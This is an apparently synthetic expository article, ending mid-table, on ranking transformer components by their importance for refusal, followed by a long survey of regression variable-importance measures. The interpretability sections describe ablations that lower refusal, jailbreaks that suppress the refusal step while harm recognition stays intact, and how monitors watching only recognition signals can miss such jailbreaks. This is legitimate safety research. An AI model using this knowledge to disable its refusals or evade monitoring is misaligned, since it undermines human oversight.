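# Ranking the components of a neural network by their importance for a safety-relevant behavior

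## What does it mean to rank the parts of a model by importance?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Almost all current ones are transformers, which stack dozens of similar layers. To rank a model's components by importance, a researcher picks a behavior, scores every component of some kind for its role in that behavior, and sorts the components by score. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. In safety work the behavior is often refusal, in which the model declines to help with something harmful. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scoring attention heads by how much ablating each one changed the model's responses to harmful requests. Researchers now have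 many ways to score components, and for refusal the resulting rankings often differ.

### The components

A transformer holds a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for each token of its input. Every layer changes that vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Each layer has an attention block and then an MLP (or feed-forward) block. Leaving out a rescaling step, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two updates as

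$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

An attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A head moves information by reading from the stream at one token's position and writing to it at another's. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

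A neuron row is one row of the weight matrix $W$ in a linear step $y = Wx + b$, and it produces one number of $y$. Transformers contain many of these steps, in both the attention blocks and the MLPs. Papers sometimes call a neuron row a neuron too, although the two are different. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) ranks neuron rows.

Features come from a second network trained on the model's activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train this second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of directions, $\hat{x} = \sum_j a_j f_j$, with only a few of the weights $a_j$ nonzero at a time. Each direction $f_j$ is a feature. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of features is usually 16 to 128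 times the length of the activation vector. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, so a ranking of features applies to an approximation of the model.

Each component's direct contribution to the final vector is one term in a sum. But the output of a head in layer 5 is also input to every later layer, and those layers respond nonlinearly, so removing the head changes more than its own term. Much of the difficulty in ranking components comes from these indirect effects.

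### Turning refusal into one number

The simplest behavior metric is the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Refusals can be identified by a search for phrases such as "I can't", a trained classifier, or a second language model acting as judge. Judges agree fairly well on refusal but much less well on unsafe compliance, its apparent opposite. In the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), changing the judge raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%, while the judges' disagreements about refusal on one model's responses nearly cancelled, with 25 in one direction and 24 in the other. Similarly, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that different evaluators' rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356.

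Judges have trouble classifying responses that fall between refusal and full compliance. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), two judges agreed on 89.1% of responses, and the largest block of disagreement was 1,580 responses that one judge called refusals and the other called partial. Newer training makes such intermediate responses more common. OpenAI built GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that stays within safety rules, and a refusal that points to alternatives (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). If ablating a component turns a flat refusal into a safe, limited answer, a yes/no refusal rate records that as a loss of refusal.

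The other common metric skips the text altogether. Before producing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and higher logits mean higher probability. Take a set $R$ of tokens that open refusals ("Unfortunately", say) and a set $C$ that open compliance ("Sure"). Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measure the evidence for refusal as a logit gap,

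$$G = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' total probabilities. If refusal openings have probability 0.6 and compliance openings 0.2, the gap is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. It takes one pass through the model instead of a whole generated response, and it registers small pushes that leave the text unchanged. It also ignores everything outside the two sets: probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same 1.1, though the response will almost certainly open some other way.

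The opening of a response is an imperfect proxy for refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, report that in Llama-3.1-8B the token "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other responses. This overstates how reliable the proxy is, because they identified refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot". Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used a language model and human review to label 11,000 responses from a smaller Llama model, with a rubric of four kinds of refusal and five of compliance. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of those refusals, and its probability was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one only about three times in four. The second study is probably the fairer guide for a mixed set of prompts.

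Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, also raise the question of where to measure the gap. A chat model without such reasoning has to choose between refusing and complying before its first response token, but a reasoning model can decide at any point along the way. For one prompt in Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi's *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), two nearly synonymous opening sentences of the reasoning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. Yet Weng and colleagues found that in six reasoning models the MLPs' push towards refusal tokens stayed weak throughout the reasoning and jumped only where the answer began. The end of the prompt can therefore be too early to measure the gap. By the start of the answer, the reasoning may already have determined the outcome, and the measurement would then miss the components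 that contributed earlier.

### What a ranking has to specify

A component's score means little until the researcher has chosen the unit to score, the behavior metric, the inputs, the comparison baseline and the importance measure. To rank components for refusal, for example, Eswar and colleagues score neuron rows by their role in a margin between refusal and compliance openings, using 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless prompt is the baseline, and they subtract a row's score on it to cancel what the two prompts share. They measure importance with one of two attribution methods or a combination of both.

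Changing any of these, such as the unit, can change the list. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. For each example of a task, they took the top 10% of units. Heads and blocks that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's list under one attribution method. For neurons, the figure was 3.9%. So a task that has a stable set of important heads and blocks may have hardly any neurons that are consistently important.

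The choice of metric matters as much. *Position* (2026) lists, among the unstated assumptions in interpretability, that the metric reflects the causal property of interest. This may not hold for refusal, because recognizing a harmful request and producing a refusal are separate processes. Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse). They found that early attention blocks did most to make harmful and harmless prompts distinguishable in the residual stream, while late MLPs added most of the harm-specific push towards refusal tokens. Two rankings labeled "safety" would therefore put different layers at the top if one measured recognition and the other measured refusal.

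As for inputs, Epifantsev and colleagues gave models the same hazardous-knowledge questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. Llama-3.1-8B refused the open-ended versions most of the time but almost always answered the multiple-choice versions with a letter. The cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, which cut the probability of the refusal token from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Anyone ranking heads for refusal on those multiple-choice prompts would be studying a behavior that barely occurs there.

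Most importance measures belong to one of four families. Magnitude measures score a component by the size of its weights or activations, on the premise that larger values tend to matter more. Attribution measures use gradients or similar backward passes to estimate how changing the component would affect the metric, without making the change. Ablation measures replace the component's output with a value such as zero or its average and record how the metric changes. Shapley-style measures, such as the Neuron Shapley method covered in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), average how much a component adds to the metric when it is switched on, across the possible orders of switching on the components.

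### What "important" can mean

Calling a head important for refusal might mean that the model uses it when refusing, that the model can't refuse without it, that it is enough to produce refusal, or that changing it changes refusal. Some of these can easily be true of a head when others are false.

Use is the weakest of the four and surprisingly hard to establish, because a component can carry a signal without anything depending on it. Weng and colleagues could tell from the MLP updates whether a prompt was harmful, but adding those updates to the residual stream did not make harmful prompts easier to identify, possibly because the stream already contained the information.

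*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if the behavior disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test sufficiency by patching. They run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, paste in the component's activation from an input that has it, and check whether the behavior occurs.

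Now suppose that heads A and B both write a refusal signal and the model refuses if at least one signal arrives. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so single ablations score both at zero, but removing both stops the refusal. Each head is sufficient for refusal but not necessary, which is called redundancy. A similar problem arises in regression when predictors carry the same information. If the model instead refuses only when both signals arrive, each head is necessary but not sufficient, which is called synergy, and single ablations attribute the entire behavior to each head. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the redundant case formally and shows that, without further assumptions, a component's success under patching does not bound the damage from ablating it, or vice versa.

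Engineers usually want the last meaning, that changing the component changes the behavior. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against reading more into it, because an intervention that shifts the output shows only one way to control it, and others may work as well. Eswar and colleagues claim that their rows are sufficient and specific, and explicitly do not claim that they are necessary. By "sufficient" they mean that zeroing the rows makes the model refuse more, not that the rows produce refusal on their own.

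### What the rankings are for

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting the components that rank lowest, and a bad ranking ruins the model. Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30% of rows ranked least important in Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 66 with their combined attribution ranking, which is already poor, and 139,874 with a ranking by average activation.

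Targeted safety edits change the top-ranked components, and a bad ranking there can have the opposite of the intended effect. The same group tried to strengthen refusal by zeroing rows that seemed to promote compliance. With attribution rankings, refusal of hateful and crime-related requests rose to between 82% and 95%. Ranking by average activation instead lowered refusal of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. Even the successful edits lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

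Rankings can also suggest which internal signals to monitor while a model runs. Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal training) leave the model's recognition of harm fairly strong and weaken only the step that writes the refusal. A monitor that watches only the recognition components could miss that failure. Their system used both the recognition and refusal signals to decide when to add a safety reminder, and it made fewer errors overall across eight models than versions using either signal alone.

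In an audit, a wrong ranking gives false assurance. Li and Subramani ablated the top-ranked heads and MLP blocks for one task and compared the damage with that from ablating other tasks' lists. Under one attribution method, ablating a task's own list did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than ablating the others' lists. Under a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. They tested tasks such as addition and science questions, but an auditor who skipped this comparison for refusal could easily mistake general-purpose components for a safety mechanism.

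### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Suppose three measures rank five components as follows.

| Rank | Measure X | Measure Y | Measure Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | A | E |
| 4 | D | D | D |
| 5 | E | E | C |

Spearman's rank correlation compares whole orderings. With $n$ items and no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Between X and Y, A and C have each moved two places, so $\sum d^2 = 8$ and $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. Between X and Z, C and E have each moved two places, and $\rho$ is again 0.6.

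For someone who will act on the top two, though, Z agrees perfectly with X, while Y agrees only in part. Jaccard overlap measures this by dividing the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items across both. X and Z have the same top two, so their overlap is 1. The top twos of X and Y contain A, B and C between them but share only B, so their overlap is 1/3. These results depend heavily on the cutoff. With the top three, X and Y overlap completely, and the overlap between X and Z drops to 2/4.

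Jaccard values also look lower than readers might expect. Two lists of equal length that share half their items score 1/3. Li and Subramani's two attribution methods had an average rank correlation of 0.36 over heads and MLP blocks, and the methods' lists for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. For refusal, Eswar and colleagues report an overlap of 3–6% between the top 1% of rows under two attribution methods, or roughly 6 to 11 shared rows per 100.

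## How do statisticians share credit among correlated predictors?

Psychologists, economists and ecologists were ranking predictors by importance decades before anyone ranked attention heads, and they also found that when two predictors carry much of the same information, scores that seem sensible differ on how much each one matters. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) traces the first such measure to Sewall Wright's 1921 work on causal paths. In small linear regressions, a reader can work out every score by hand, so noise and poor approximation can't explain the differences between them.

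### Why R-squared is hard to divide

A linear regression predicts an outcome $Y$ from a weighted sum of predictors,

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_p X_p + \varepsilon$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the prediction when $X_j$ rises by one unit and the other predictors stay where they are, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. To make coefficients comparable, analysts usually standardize the variables, rescaling each to mean 0 and variance 1. $R^2$ is the share of $Y$'s variance that the predictors explain together. With standardized variables, and $\rho_{jk}$ for the correlation between two predictors,

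$$R^2 = \sum_j \beta_j^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} \beta_j \beta_k \rho_{jk}$$

If the predictors are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero, each predictor's share is $\beta_j^2$, and all the measures in this section agree. But predictors in observational data are typically correlated, as Grömping (2007) points out in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. The second sum then belongs to pairs of predictors, and the equation doesn't determine how to split it among individual predictors.

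Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ correlate at 0.9 and each have a coefficient of 0.4, while $X_3$ is uncorrelated with both and has a coefficient of 0.3. Then

$$R^2 = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 2(0.4)(0.4)(0.9) = 0.698$$

The joint term is 0.288, about two fifths of the total. $X_3$'s share is 0.09 by any measure. $X_1$'s share, and even whether it ranks above $X_3$, depends on the measure.

### Scores that do not add up

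The squared correlation $r_j^2$ is the share of the variance in $Y$ that $X_j$ explains when it is the only predictor. Here $r_1 = 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.76$, so $X_1$ scores 0.578, while $X_3$ scores 0.09. This method counts the variance that $X_1$ and $X_2$ both explain twice, once for each predictor, so the three scores total 1.245 even though the shares of variance should total at most 1.

The squared standardized coefficient $\beta_j^2$ leaves out the joint term. $X_1$ scores 0.16, still ahead of $X_3$, and the total is only 0.41. High collinearity can also inflate the coefficients and even change their signs, as Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019) note in *Contribution of individual variables to the regression sum of squares*.

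A third score is the drop in $R^2$ when the analyst removes $X_j$ and refits the regression. Richard Darlington discussed it in 1968 under the name usefulness, and others call it the unique contribution:

$$U_j = R^2 - R^2_{\text{without } j} = \beta_j^2\,(1 - R^2_{j \mid \text{rest}})$$

where $R^2_{j \mid \text{rest}}$ is the share of $X_j$'s own variance that the other predictors explain. This is leave-one-out importance for a regression. For $X_1$ it comes to $0.16 \times 0.19 = 0.030$, well below $X_3$'s 0.09, so the order reverses. Removing $X_1$ costs little because $X_2$ takes over most of its work in the refitted model. With these coefficients the reversal happens once the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ passes about 0.66.

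Usefulness ranks predictors exactly as their t statistics do, so anyone who judges importance by the p-values in a regression table is ranking by unique contribution. It is probably the importance measure that people most often use without knowing it. In the example, the unique contributions total 0.151, which leaves 0.547 of the explained variance not credited to any predictor.

### Pratt's product and suppressors

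Users often want shares that sum to $R^2$. In 1960 Paul Hoffman proposed multiplying each coefficient by the matching correlation,

$$P_j = \beta_j r_j$$

and in 1987 John Pratt gave a set of criteria that appear to justify the formula, which now usually carries his name. The products always sum to $R^2$. In the example $X_1$ gets $0.4 \times 0.76 = 0.304$, and so does $X_2$.

Pratt's method gives a predictor a negative share when its coefficient and its correlation with $Y$ have opposite signs. This happens with some suppressors, which are predictors that help mainly by cancelling irrelevant variation in another predictor. Shabuz and Garthwaite simulated a case with two predictors that correlate at 0.803 and together predict $Y$ perfectly. $X_1$ has a coefficient of 1.499 and a correlation with $Y$ of 0.893. $X_2$ has a coefficient of −0.755 but a positive correlation of 0.450. Their Pratt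 shares are roughly 1.34 and −0.34.

A share of minus 34% of the variance is hard to interpret. It doesn't mean that $X_2$ is harmful, since adding $X_2$ raises $R^2$ from 0.80 to 1.00. Grömping considers non-negative shares indispensable and so rejects Pratt's product. Pratt's criteria have persuaded some statisticians to reconsider the measure, but the objection seems decisive for a ranking, because sorting by Pratt's product would put this $X_2$ below a column of random numbers.

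A suppressor can also be uncorrelated with the outcome. Squared correlation then gives it a score of zero, even if its unique contribution to the regression is large.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose an analyst adds predictors to a regression one at a time and writes down how much $R^2$ rises at each step. The increments always sum to the final $R^2$, but their sizes depend on the order. In the first example $X_1$ adds 0.578 if it comes before $X_2$ and 0.030 if it comes after. In a 1980 textbook Lindeman, Merenda and Gold suggested averaging the increments over every possible order, and statisticians now call the result LMG after their initials:

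$$\text{LMG}_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{r}\left[R^2(S_j(r) \cup \{j\}) - R^2(S_j(r))\right]$$

Here $r$ runs over the $p!$ orders, $S_j(r)$ is the set of predictors ahead of $X_j$ in order $r$, and $R^2(S)$ is the fit using only the predictors in $S$. $X_1$ adds 0.578 in the half of the orders where it comes before $X_2$, and 0.030 in the other half. $X_3$ doesn't change either amount, so $X_1$ gets $(0.578 + 0.030)/2 = 0.304$.

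Few people noticed the textbook proposal, and several rediscovered it. William Kruskal drew attention to averaging over orderings in 1987. Chevan and Sutherland published a more general version, hierarchical partitioning, in 1991, and John Stufken pointed out in 1992 that it is the Shapley value from game theory. David Budescu reached the same numbers through dominance analysis in 1993, and Lipovetsky and Conklin derived them from game theory in 2001.

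The Shapley value is a rule from 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, set out the correspondence: the predictors are the players, and a coalition $S$ earns $R^2(S)$. Collecting the orders that put the same predictors ahead of $X_j$ gives

$$\text{LMG}_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[R^2(S \cup \{j\}) - R^2(S)\right]$$

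which is Shapley's formula with $R^2$ as the value function. $R^2$ suits the role because it is zero with no predictors and never falls when the analyst adds one, so the shares can't be negative and they sum to the full model's fit. Neuron Shapley applies the same formula to the components of a network.

Budescu's version averages $X_j$'s increments over all submodels of each size, then averages those means across sizes. The result, called the general dominance index, equals LMG. Dominance analysis also has a stricter comparison, complete dominance, which requires one predictor to add more than another to every submodel that contains neither. In the first example, $X_1$ adds more than $X_3$ to an empty model but less than $X_3$ to a model that already has $X_2$, so neither completely dominates the other. Reporting this seems to describe the pair more fairly than any single number. The method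 remains popular in psychology, where *Comparing Facets of Emotion Dysregulation as Daily Cannabis Use Predictors* argues that correlations and standardized coefficients can't establish the relative importance of overlapping predictors.

The number of regressions LMG requires doubles with every extra predictor. Ten predictors need 1,024, counting the regression with no predictors. Shabuz and Garthwaite could compute LMG for 12 predictors in 0.28 seconds but not for 20 with the same software. Their simulations suggest that about 500 random orders of the predictors give a good approximation.

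### Two alternatives to LMG

Jeff Johnson's relative weights, published in 2000, avoid the submodels altogether. The method first replaces the predictors with uncorrelated counterparts $Z_1, \dots, Z_p$, chosen to stay as close as possible to the originals. Because the counterparts are uncorrelated, $Z_k$'s share of $R^2$ is just its squared correlation with $Y$. The method then hands each share back to the original predictors in proportion to their squared correlations with $Z_k$:

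$$\text{RW}_j = \sum_k \text{cor}(X_j, Z_k)^2 \; \text{cor}(Z_k, Y)^2$$

When two predictors correlate at 0.9, each has a correlation of 0.847 with its own counterpart and 0.531 with the other's. So 72% of a counterpart's credit goes to its own predictor and 28% to the other one. The results equal LMG exactly for two predictors and are usually close for three or more. Abraham Genizi published this measure in 1993, before it was rediscovered.

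Barry Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition, or PMVD, keeps LMG's increments but weights the orders unequally:

$$\text{PMVD}_j = \sum_r w(r)\left[R^2(S_j(r) \cup \{j\}) - R^2(S_j(r))\right], \qquad w(r) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{p-1} \frac{1}{R^2 - R^2(r_1, \dots, r_i)}$$

Each denominator is the part of the full $R^2$ that the first $i$ predictors in the order leave unexplained. An order therefore gets a large weight when its early predictors leave little for the later ones to explain. With two predictors, the order $(X_1, X_2)$ has weight $\beta_1^2/(\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2)$. Feldman designed the weights so that if a predictor's coefficient is exactly zero, only orders that put that predictor last, where it adds nothing, get any weight.

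### Should a predictor with a zero coefficient get credit?

LMG, relative weights, Pratt's product and PMVD all assign 0.304 to each of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the first example, because the two predictors are interchangeable. The measures give different results in a second example, where $X_1$ has a coefficient of 0.6, $X_2$ has a coefficient of 0, and their correlation is 0.9, so $R^2$ is 0.36.

| Measure | Example 1: $X_1$ / $X_3$ | Example 2: $X_1$ / $X_2$ | Shares sum to $R^2$? |
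|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.578 / 0.09 | 0.360 / 0.292 | No |
| Squared coefficient | 0.160 / 0.09 | 0.360 / 0 | No |
| Unique contribution | 0.030 / 0.09 | 0.068 / 0 | No |
| Pratt's product | 0.304 / 0.09 | 0.360 / 0 | Yes |
| LMG | 0.304 / 0.09 | 0.214 / 0.146 | Yes |
| Relative weights | 0.304 / 0.09 | 0.214 / 0.146 | Yes |
| PMVD | 0.304 / 0.09 | 0.360 / 0 | Yes |

LMG gives 0.146, about 40% of the explained variance, to a predictor that does not appear in the equation. For two predictors Grömping derives

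$$\text{LMG}_1 = \beta_1^2 + \beta_1\beta_2\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_2^2 - \beta_1^2)\rho^2$$

Each predictor gets half of the joint term. The last term then moves credit from the predictor with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller coefficient. In the second example, $X_2$'s entire share comes from this transfer.

Feldman held that an acceptable measure must meet four conditions: the shares sum to the explained variance, no share is negative, a predictor with a nonzero coefficient gets a nonzero share, and a predictor with a zero coefficient gets no share (exclusion). PMVD meets all four. LMG fails only exclusion, but Feldman considered that disqualifying.

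Grömping replies that whether a predictor with a zero coefficient should get a zero score depends on the causal structure. Suppose $Y$ is an exam result, $X_1$ is hours of study, and $X_2$ is motivation, which affects the result only by making students study more. Motivation's coefficient is zero once hours are in the regression. But raising motivation by one standard deviation would raise study by 0.9 standard deviations and the result by 0.54, so it would be odd to call motivation unimportant. If $X_2$ is instead the number of pages of notes a student fills, a by-product of studying with no effect of its own, then zero is the right score, because giving students pre-filled notebooks would not improve their results. The correlations and coefficients can be identical in both cases, so no measure computed from them can distinguish the two.

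LMG's averaging is a compromise between these possibilities. When $X_2$ enters first, it gets $0.54^2 = 0.292$, the square of motivation's total effect. When it enters last, it gets 0, which is right for the notebooks. LMG reports the midpoint, 0.146, which is correct for neither kind of $X_2$. An analyst who knows the causal order has no reason to average and can use the increments from that order. Grömping accordingly recommends LMG when the user has a causal question and doesn't know the causal order, and PMVD when exclusion is essential. Coleman makes nearly the same distinction, calling LMG a measure for explanation and PMVD one for prediction.

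Even a correct causal order is a limited guide to action. Grömping warns that intervening on one predictor may change its correlations with the others, and the variance of the outcome can then change in ways that can't be predicted from the original shares.

### What exclusion buys and what it costs

The argument for exclusion is strong when the goal is prediction, as Shabuz and Garthwaite's reanalysis of 82 observations from a petroleum refinery shows. The data had four predictors of octane. The evidence for $X_3$ was doubtful (p = 0.07), and dropping it lowered $R^2$ only from 0.905 to 0.902. LMG still assigned it 0.150, more than twice the 0.064 for $X_2$, whose coefficient was clearly different from zero. $X_3$ describes the composition of the feed and has a correlation of −0.72 with the process conditions. If operators adjust the process to suit the feed, some of that credit may be fair.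 Otherwise, LMG has credited $X_3$ merely for being correlated with predictors that matter.

An obvious remedy is to delete predictors with zero coefficients before computing LMG, which Coleman says analysts often do. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give an example that shows the weakness of this approach. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3$, where $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$, and $X_2$ is independent of both. The Shapley share of $X_3$ is 0.2028, while proportional marginal effects, an extension of PMVD beyond linear models, give it 0.0000005. If the coefficient were exactly zero, deleting $X_3$ would reduce its Shapley share from about a fifth to zero, so the result of the two-step remedy depends heavily on whether a negligible coefficient is treated as zero.

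Cho and Joseph also consider a data set in which all $p$ predictors are perfectly correlated and the outcome depends on two of them. Each predictor's Shapley share is $1/p$, so adding more of them shrinks every share towards zero. They concede that in this extreme case one can't tell from the data which predictors belong in the equation.

LMG shares also depend on how the analyst has coded the other predictors. Shabuz and Garthwaite predicted US employment from 1947 to 1962 using a price index, national product, unemployment and the size of the armed forces. The price index and national product correlate at 0.992. Replacing them with their rescaled sum and difference changed neither $R^2$ nor the coefficients of the other two predictors, but it raised unemployment's LMG share from 0.104 to 0.156. Before the change, at least one of the two correlated predictors came before unemployment in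 two thirds of the orders, leaving less variance for unemployment to explain. Afterwards, only the sum could have this effect, and it came before unemployment in half of the orders.

Satisfying exclusion makes PMVD less stable. As the correlation in the second example approaches 1, LMG shares move smoothly towards 0.18 each, while PMVD shares stay at 0.36 and 0. If the true coefficients were swapped, PMVD would give 0 and 0.36. With predictors that similar, a finite sample can barely distinguish the two cases, so PMVD estimates can swing from one to the other. Grömping simulated four-predictor regressions 500 times per setting and found PMVD distinctly more variable than LMG when correlations were positive. PMVD did better in some settings, notably for predictors with coefficients of exactly zero, but its advantages were typically much smaller than LMG's. PMVD also faced a legal obstacle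 in the United States, where Coleman reports that software implementing it was under patent.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) rejects Shapley-style measures because a predictor with a zero coefficient can score nearly as high as the one it correlates with. It also rejects unique-contribution measures because the scores of both predictors in a pair fall towards zero as their correlation approaches 1. Grömping is less critical. She finds that LMG and PMVD often rank predictors in the same order even when the shares differ, and she suggests computing both. If the two results differ sharply, some predictor's importance depends on a causal assumption, which the analyst should probably investigate before choosing a measure.

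### How far to trust relative weights

Johnson justified the step in relative weights that returns credit to the original predictors (the $X$s) by regressing them on their uncorrelated counterparts (the $Z$s). In 2014, Roland Thomas and colleagues argued that this reasoning is flawed and that researchers should stop using the method, however well it performs. According to Shabuz and Garthwaite, part of the problem is that such a regression describes how the $Z$s determine the $X$s and gives no direct path from the $X$s to the outcome $Y$. They prefer to interpret the same numbers as squared correlations, which have no direction.

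In *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, Chang and Chen (2025) defend relative weights on other grounds, as one member of a family of measures. Each measure in the family makes the predictors uncorrelated (orthogonalization) and then returns the credit to the original predictors by some rule (reallocation). On this view, relative weights are just a fast approximation to LMG. This answers the objection from Thomas and colleagues, but it leaves the method's closeness to LMG as its only justification.

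To check that, Chang and Chen simulated regressions with 3 to 10 predictors over a wide range of correlation patterns. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs appear in the same order in both lists. Average agreement between relative weights and LMG fell from 0.94 with three predictors to 0.88 with ten. Agreement depended heavily on the choice of uncorrelated stand-ins. With standardized principal components, probably the most familiar way to decorrelate data, and the same reallocation rule, agreement with LMG was about zero.

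Relative weights do worst when a single common factor accounts for much of the variation in all the predictors. Each original predictor then correlates about equally with every counterpart, so the reallocation produces nearly equal shares. Strong predictors score too low and weak ones too high, which Chang and Chen call the leveling problem. In a data set of 324 job-performance ratings with seven predictors, the strongest predictor had 21.3% of the explained variance under LMG and 19.1% under relative weights, and tau was 0.81. An older reallocation rule, which Green, Carroll and DeSarbo proposed in 1978, reached a tau of 0.90 on the same data, but it is biased towards predictors that the others can almost reproduce.

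Small differences in score can also produce large differences in rank. In another of Shabuz and Garthwaite's simulations, $X_1$ had the highest correlation with $Y$ of six predictors (0.805) but a coefficient of only 0.010. LMG ranked it first with 0.170, and relative weights ranked it last with 0.137. The other five predictors scored between 0.145 and 0.164 on both measures. Shabuz and Garthwaite thought first place was inappropriate for $X_1$, but last place is arguably no better supported because the scores are so close.

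### Ranking predictors in order to choose them

Methodologists have generally advised against using relative importance to select predictors and recommended it only for explaining an existing model. Chang and Chen (2025) tested that advice in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*. They ranked the predictors with several measures, added them to a regression in rank order, and used separate validation data to decide when to stop.

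In some of their simulations, three predictors had coefficients of 5 and a fourth, the suppressor, had a negative coefficient that made its correlation with $Y$ exactly zero. Ranking by correlation necessarily failed in these simulations. LMG and relative weights did much better, although no method recovered all the true predictors in the hardest cases. When the true predictors formed a correlated cluster, selection by importance identified them more accurately than the lasso, a standard method that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The lasso still predicted better in the smaller simulations until Chang and Chen added a shrinkage penalty of their own.

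A cruder measure often did better than relative weights. It stops after the first step, giving each predictor all of its own counterpart's credit and sharing none with the other predictors. In the second example, it gives 0.258 for $X_1$ and 0.102 for $X_2$, compared with 0.214 and 0.146 under relative weights. These scores approximate LMG less well but separate the predictor in the equation more clearly from the one outside it. With 100 observations and 1,000 candidate predictors, the cruder measure consistently ranked predictors better than relative weights did, especially under strong correlation. Chang and Chen attribute this to a difference in aims. Dividing credit fairly among overlapping predictors helps explain a model, but it can make relevant predictors harder to tell from irrelevant ones, which is what selection requires.

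## Why do statisticians still disagree about variable importance?

LMG, PMVD and competing measures divide up the $R^2$ of a linear regression. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks have no coefficients to standardize, so statisticians now usually define importance through prediction error, which can be measured for any model. The newer measures differ in how they treat correlated predictors, much as the older ones do. Some also depend on what a model predicts for inputs unlike any in its data, a problem that is easy to miss in linear regression.

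### Four measures for any model

Let $\mu(X)$ be the best possible prediction of $Y$ from all $d$ predictors, and $\mu_{-j}(X)$ the best prediction without $X_j$. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, is the rise in expected squared error when the analyst drops $X_j$ and refits:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = E[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2] - E[(Y-\mu(X))^2] = E\big[\text{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]$$

The last expression is the average variance that remains in the best prediction when all predictors except $X_j$ are known. In a linear regression, LOCO equals the unique contribution multiplied by the variance of $Y$.

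Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced with random forests in 2001, needs no refitting. The analyst shuffles the column of values for $X_j$, runs the existing model on the altered data, and records the rise in error. Conditional permutation also uses the existing model but draws the new value of $X_j$ from its distribution given the other predictors. For example, it might replace a tall person's weight with another tall person's weight. Du, Roeder and Wasserman prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) that the rise in squared error under conditional permutation is exactly twice LOCO if the model is the best possible one.

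Shapley importance averages LOCO over submodels. It takes the drop in error when $X_j$ is added to each smaller model and averages these drops with the same weights as LMG. For a linear regression, the result is LMG, apart from the scale of $Y$.

In the earlier regression, $X_1$ and $X_2$ correlate at 0.9 and each have a coefficient of 0.4, while $X_3$ is independent of both and has a coefficient of 0.3.

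| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
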